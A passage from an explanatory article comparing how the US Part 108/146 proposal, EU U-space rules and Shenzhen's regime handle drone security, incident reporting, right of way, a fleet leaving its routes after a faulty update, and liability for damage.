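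Manufacturers would have to protect their drones against unauthorized electronic access, including malware and tampering with software from outside suppliers. Crowell & Moring notes that this duty does not cover jamming. A drone could therefore meet the requirement and still lose its way when someone jams its satellite signals.

The rules on software changes mostly concern documentation. Traffic service providers would need a system for managing changes and would have to record software revisions. Manufacturers would have to record each design's configuration and issue safety bulletins when they find a problem. These records would help investigators trace a faulty update, but they wouldn't limit how many drones receive it on the first day.

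A manufacturer would declare that its drone meets an accepted industry standard, and the FAA would rely on that declaration instead of issuing a traditional airworthiness certificate. Remote ID already works this way, and in tests by Bagnall and colleagues, some transmitters with accepted declarations sent wrong altitudes and coordinates. For a learned controller, the declaration's value would depend largely on how thoroughly the standard required manufacturers to test its behavior in unfamiliar traffic.

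### Reports that arrive after the drones have landed

Operators would have to report unplanned landings, loss of control or communication, failures of a traffic service, and malfunctions that take a drone into an unauthorized area. They would also have to report any flight that causes more than $500 in property damage. Most reports would be due within ten days. Reports of security breaches would be due within 96 hours and would have to describe the weakness that let the intruder in.

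Crowell & Moring points out that the 96 hours would run from the breach, not from its discovery. An operator that discovered an intrusion a week later would already have missed the deadline. This would give companies a reason to look for intrusions quickly, but it could also discourage them from reporting an old breach.

The rules might not require a report for some deviations. A drone that crosses a competitor's block and still delivers its parcel has made no unplanned landing and perhaps entered no unauthorized area. If a faulty map caused the deviation, it could recur for weeks. Data service providers already report to the FAA monthly, according to the agency's guide, *ADSP Monthly Report* (2024). Requiring those reports to include every departure from an operational intent would help fill this gap.

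Traffic software companies have welcomed Part 146. In Unmanned Airspace's *The FAA’s BVLOS NPRM*, Amit Ganjoo of ANRA calls it "the missing regulatory link for UTM". Lint, who handles regulatory affairs at another supplier, SkyGrid, argues that the final rule should keep it, because without it operators could not rely on certified services. Both companies sell such services, but the argument is sound, because a duty to compare flight plans does little good if nobody checks the software that compares them.

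### Who gives way to whom?

The most disputed part of the proposal concerns crewed aircraft. Today small drones must yield to all other aircraft, according to eCFR's *Operation near aircraft; right-of-way rules*. Under the proposal, a Part 108 drone would have priority over a crewed aircraft unless that aircraft was:

- broadcasting its position by ADS-B or an approved alternative device
- in Class B or C airspace, the controlled airspace around busier airports
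- taking off from or landing at an airport or heliport
- over a Category 5 area.

These exceptions come from the FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026), the notice that reopened debate on the proposal for two weeks in January. More than half of the roughly 3,100 comments already submitted discussed right of way.

The agricultural pilots' association NAAA says in *FAA Releases Proposed Rule for Drone BVLOS Operations* (2025) that many of the provisions "severely endanger low-altitude crewed aircraft". Crop dusters work at the same heights as delivery drones, often away from airports. A pilot has to see a drone to give way to it. If a crop duster flying at 60 meters per second meets a drone head-on at 30, a pilot who first sees it 500 meters away has less than six seconds to avoid it. Some police and other public aircraft also have permission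 not to broadcast their position, so the rule could require their pilots to yield to a drone they can't see.

The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA) wants to keep the principle that the less maneuverable aircraft has priority. It also wants every drone flying beyond visual line of sight to be able to detect and avoid all aircraft, whether or not they broadcast their position.

Aerospace America reported that drone companies objected to the hardware the proposal would require. Some commenters told the FAA that equipment for detecting aircraft that don't broadcast their position would be prohibitively expensive and hadn't been shown to improve safety. Many preferred that crewed aircraft broadcast their position, perhaps with a cheap portable device. Participants at two FAA meetings with manufacturers and industry associations in January generally supported this idea, though some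 favored a detection requirement for drones.

The FAA had considered requiring ADS-B for crewed aircraft below 500 feet but was concerned about the cost. *Part 108 Update*, from the law firm Adams and Reese, suggests that with its January questions the agency could be preparing to require all crewed aircraft to broadcast.

Broadcasting is probably the cheaper way to prevent most collisions, since it works at long range and in cloud. But it is a weak defense against a drone that has its own position wrong, because the drone can compare a helicopter's correct position with its own false one and turn toward the helicopter. Cameras and radar still work in this case because they measure the other aircraft's direction from the drone itself. The case for AOPA's demand is therefore strongest for stray drones, even if the sensors are too expensive or heavy to put on every delivery drone today.

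### Europe's law is ahead of its airspace

Europe has had rules for drone traffic services since January 2023, when Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/664 began to apply. They cover only airspace that a country has designated as U-space. There, operators must use four services: network identification, information about restricted areas, flight authorization, and information about nearby traffic.

Each country decides whether to require conformance monitoring after assessing the risks in the area. Where monitoring is required, the provider must warn the operator when a drone exceeds the permitted deviation. It must also alert nearby operators, other service providers and the relevant air traffic control units, all of which must acknowledge the alert. This duty is much clearer than the one in the ASTM standard, which makes live alerts optional.

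European law also settles part of what is disputed in the United States. In U-space airspace without air traffic control, crewed aircraft must be electronically visible to the service providers. In controlled airspace, air traffic control can temporarily close part of the area to drones.

The roll-out of U-space has been slow. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, issued its first certificate for a U-space service provider only in 2025, to ANRA. Amazon tested its drones in San Salvo, Italy, but dropped its Italian delivery plans in December 2025, citing wider business regulation rather than the aviation authorities. The duty to alert neighboring operators does not apply to a drone flying over a city outside any U-space area.

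The EU's information security regulation for aviation, (EU) 2023/203, known as Part-IS, has required U-space service providers and many other aviation organizations to manage security risks systematically since February 2026. They must report serious incidents within 72 hours of discovering them, whereas the deadline in the American proposal does not run from discovery. The regulation does not list ordinary drone operators, so it covers an intrusion into a provider's planning software but may not cover one into a delivery company's fleet control system.

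The EU's AI Act leaves drone design largely to aviation law. EASA published its first proposal for detailed AI specifications in November 2025. Its 2024 guidance covered systems that learn from datasets and left reinforcement learning for later. That is a considerable gap for drone traffic, because researchers mostly use reinforcement learning to train the controllers that keep drones apart.

### Shenzhen and the air traffic authority

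In China, the authorities have a more direct role. National regulations that took effect in January 2024 require operators to get approval for flights controlled through the mobile network or the internet, and for drones flown as a group. Companies with regular flights in a fixed area can get long-term approval and then notify the air traffic authority by noon the day before each flight. Drones must give way to crewed aircraft.

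Shenzhen, a city of more than 17 million people next to Hong Kong, has used these rules on a large scale. The city reported about 776,000 cargo drone flights in 2024, or some 2,100 a day. Its own regulations, in force since February 2024, provide for coordination between the city, the civil aviation authorities and the military. A shared digital system called SILAS helps plan and monitor low-altitude flights.

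Fixed routes and central approval should make a stray drone easier to recognize. All but the smallest drones must also send identification data to a national platform, so the authorities don't have to ask each company where its drones are.

When something goes wrong in flight, the operator must deal with it and obey the air traffic authority's instructions. If the problem affects flight safety, the operator must report it within 24 hours of landing. The duty to obey gives the authority a clear right to order a halt, and the American traffic services have no close equivalent. The order still has to go through the operator, so it wouldn't help if an intruder had locked the operator out of its own system.

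### A tenth of a fleet leaves its routes

Suppose a company has 100 drones in service and a faulty update sends ten of them off their routes within the same minute.

| | American proposal | European U-space area | Shenzhen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must notice | The operator and its conformance monitoring service | The operator, and its service provider if the country requires monitoring | The operator, though the authorities also receive drone data |
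| Who must warn others | Depends on the traffic standard that the FAA accepts | The service provider, if the country requires monitoring | The operator, working with the air traffic authority |
| Who may stop the fleet | The operator's supervisor; the FAA can suspend its approval or close airspace | The operator; authorities can suspend its approval or restrict airspace | The operator, which must obey the air traffic authority |
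| Deadline for a report | 10 days, or 96 hours for a security breach | Usually 72 hours, if the event is reportable | 24 hours after landing |
| Who pays for damage | Usually whoever was at fault | Depends on the country | Generally the operator |

In the United States, the flight coordinator should see the ten drones leave their blocks, and the supervisor could stop further launches. Other operators would need a warning within seconds, and this part of the proposal depends most on technical standards. If the FAA accepted F3548-21 without requiring live alerts, the company could know that its ten drones had strayed while Wing's software still showed their old plans. The FAA could ground the fleet afterward, but the drones would probably have come down before it knew what had happened.

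Europe has the best rule for warning others, but it applies only where a country has designated the area and required monitoring. Its reporting rules are less complete, because Regulation (EU) 376/2014 mostly exempts drones that don't need certification unless someone was killed or seriously injured or a crewed aircraft was involved. Ten such drones could stray and land in gardens without the regulation requiring a report, although an operator's approval may set stricter conditions.

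Each regime requires identification or position reports, but the rules don't generally require a city to have an independent way of checking those reports. If drones leave their routes but keep reporting positions on them, none of these arrangements works as intended, and the false reports mislead the platform in China as easily as an American supplier.

### Who pays

The American proposal makes the operating company responsible to the aviation authority for following the rules, but state courts would handle most claims for injury or damage. In most states, someone hit by a falling drone would have to show that the operator was careless or that the product was defective. Breaking a federal safety rule could help prove carelessness, and the flight records that Part 108 requires would provide evidence.

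European countries have their own liability laws. In Germany, the holder of an aircraft is generally liable for injuries and damage to others, even without proof of fault. EU law requires liability insurance for drones as heavy as Amazon's. China requires it for all commercial drone flights. Under Article 1238 of China's Civil Code, the operator of a civil aircraft is liable unless the victim caused the harm deliberately.

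If a software update caused the damage, the operator may try to recover the money from the manufacturer. A new European directive, (EU) 2024/2853, treats software as a product and makes its manufacturer liable for defects, including those an update introduces. It applies only to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, and excludes damage to property used solely for business. It could therefore cover a family's damaged roof but not the three drones a rival company lost in the same incident.
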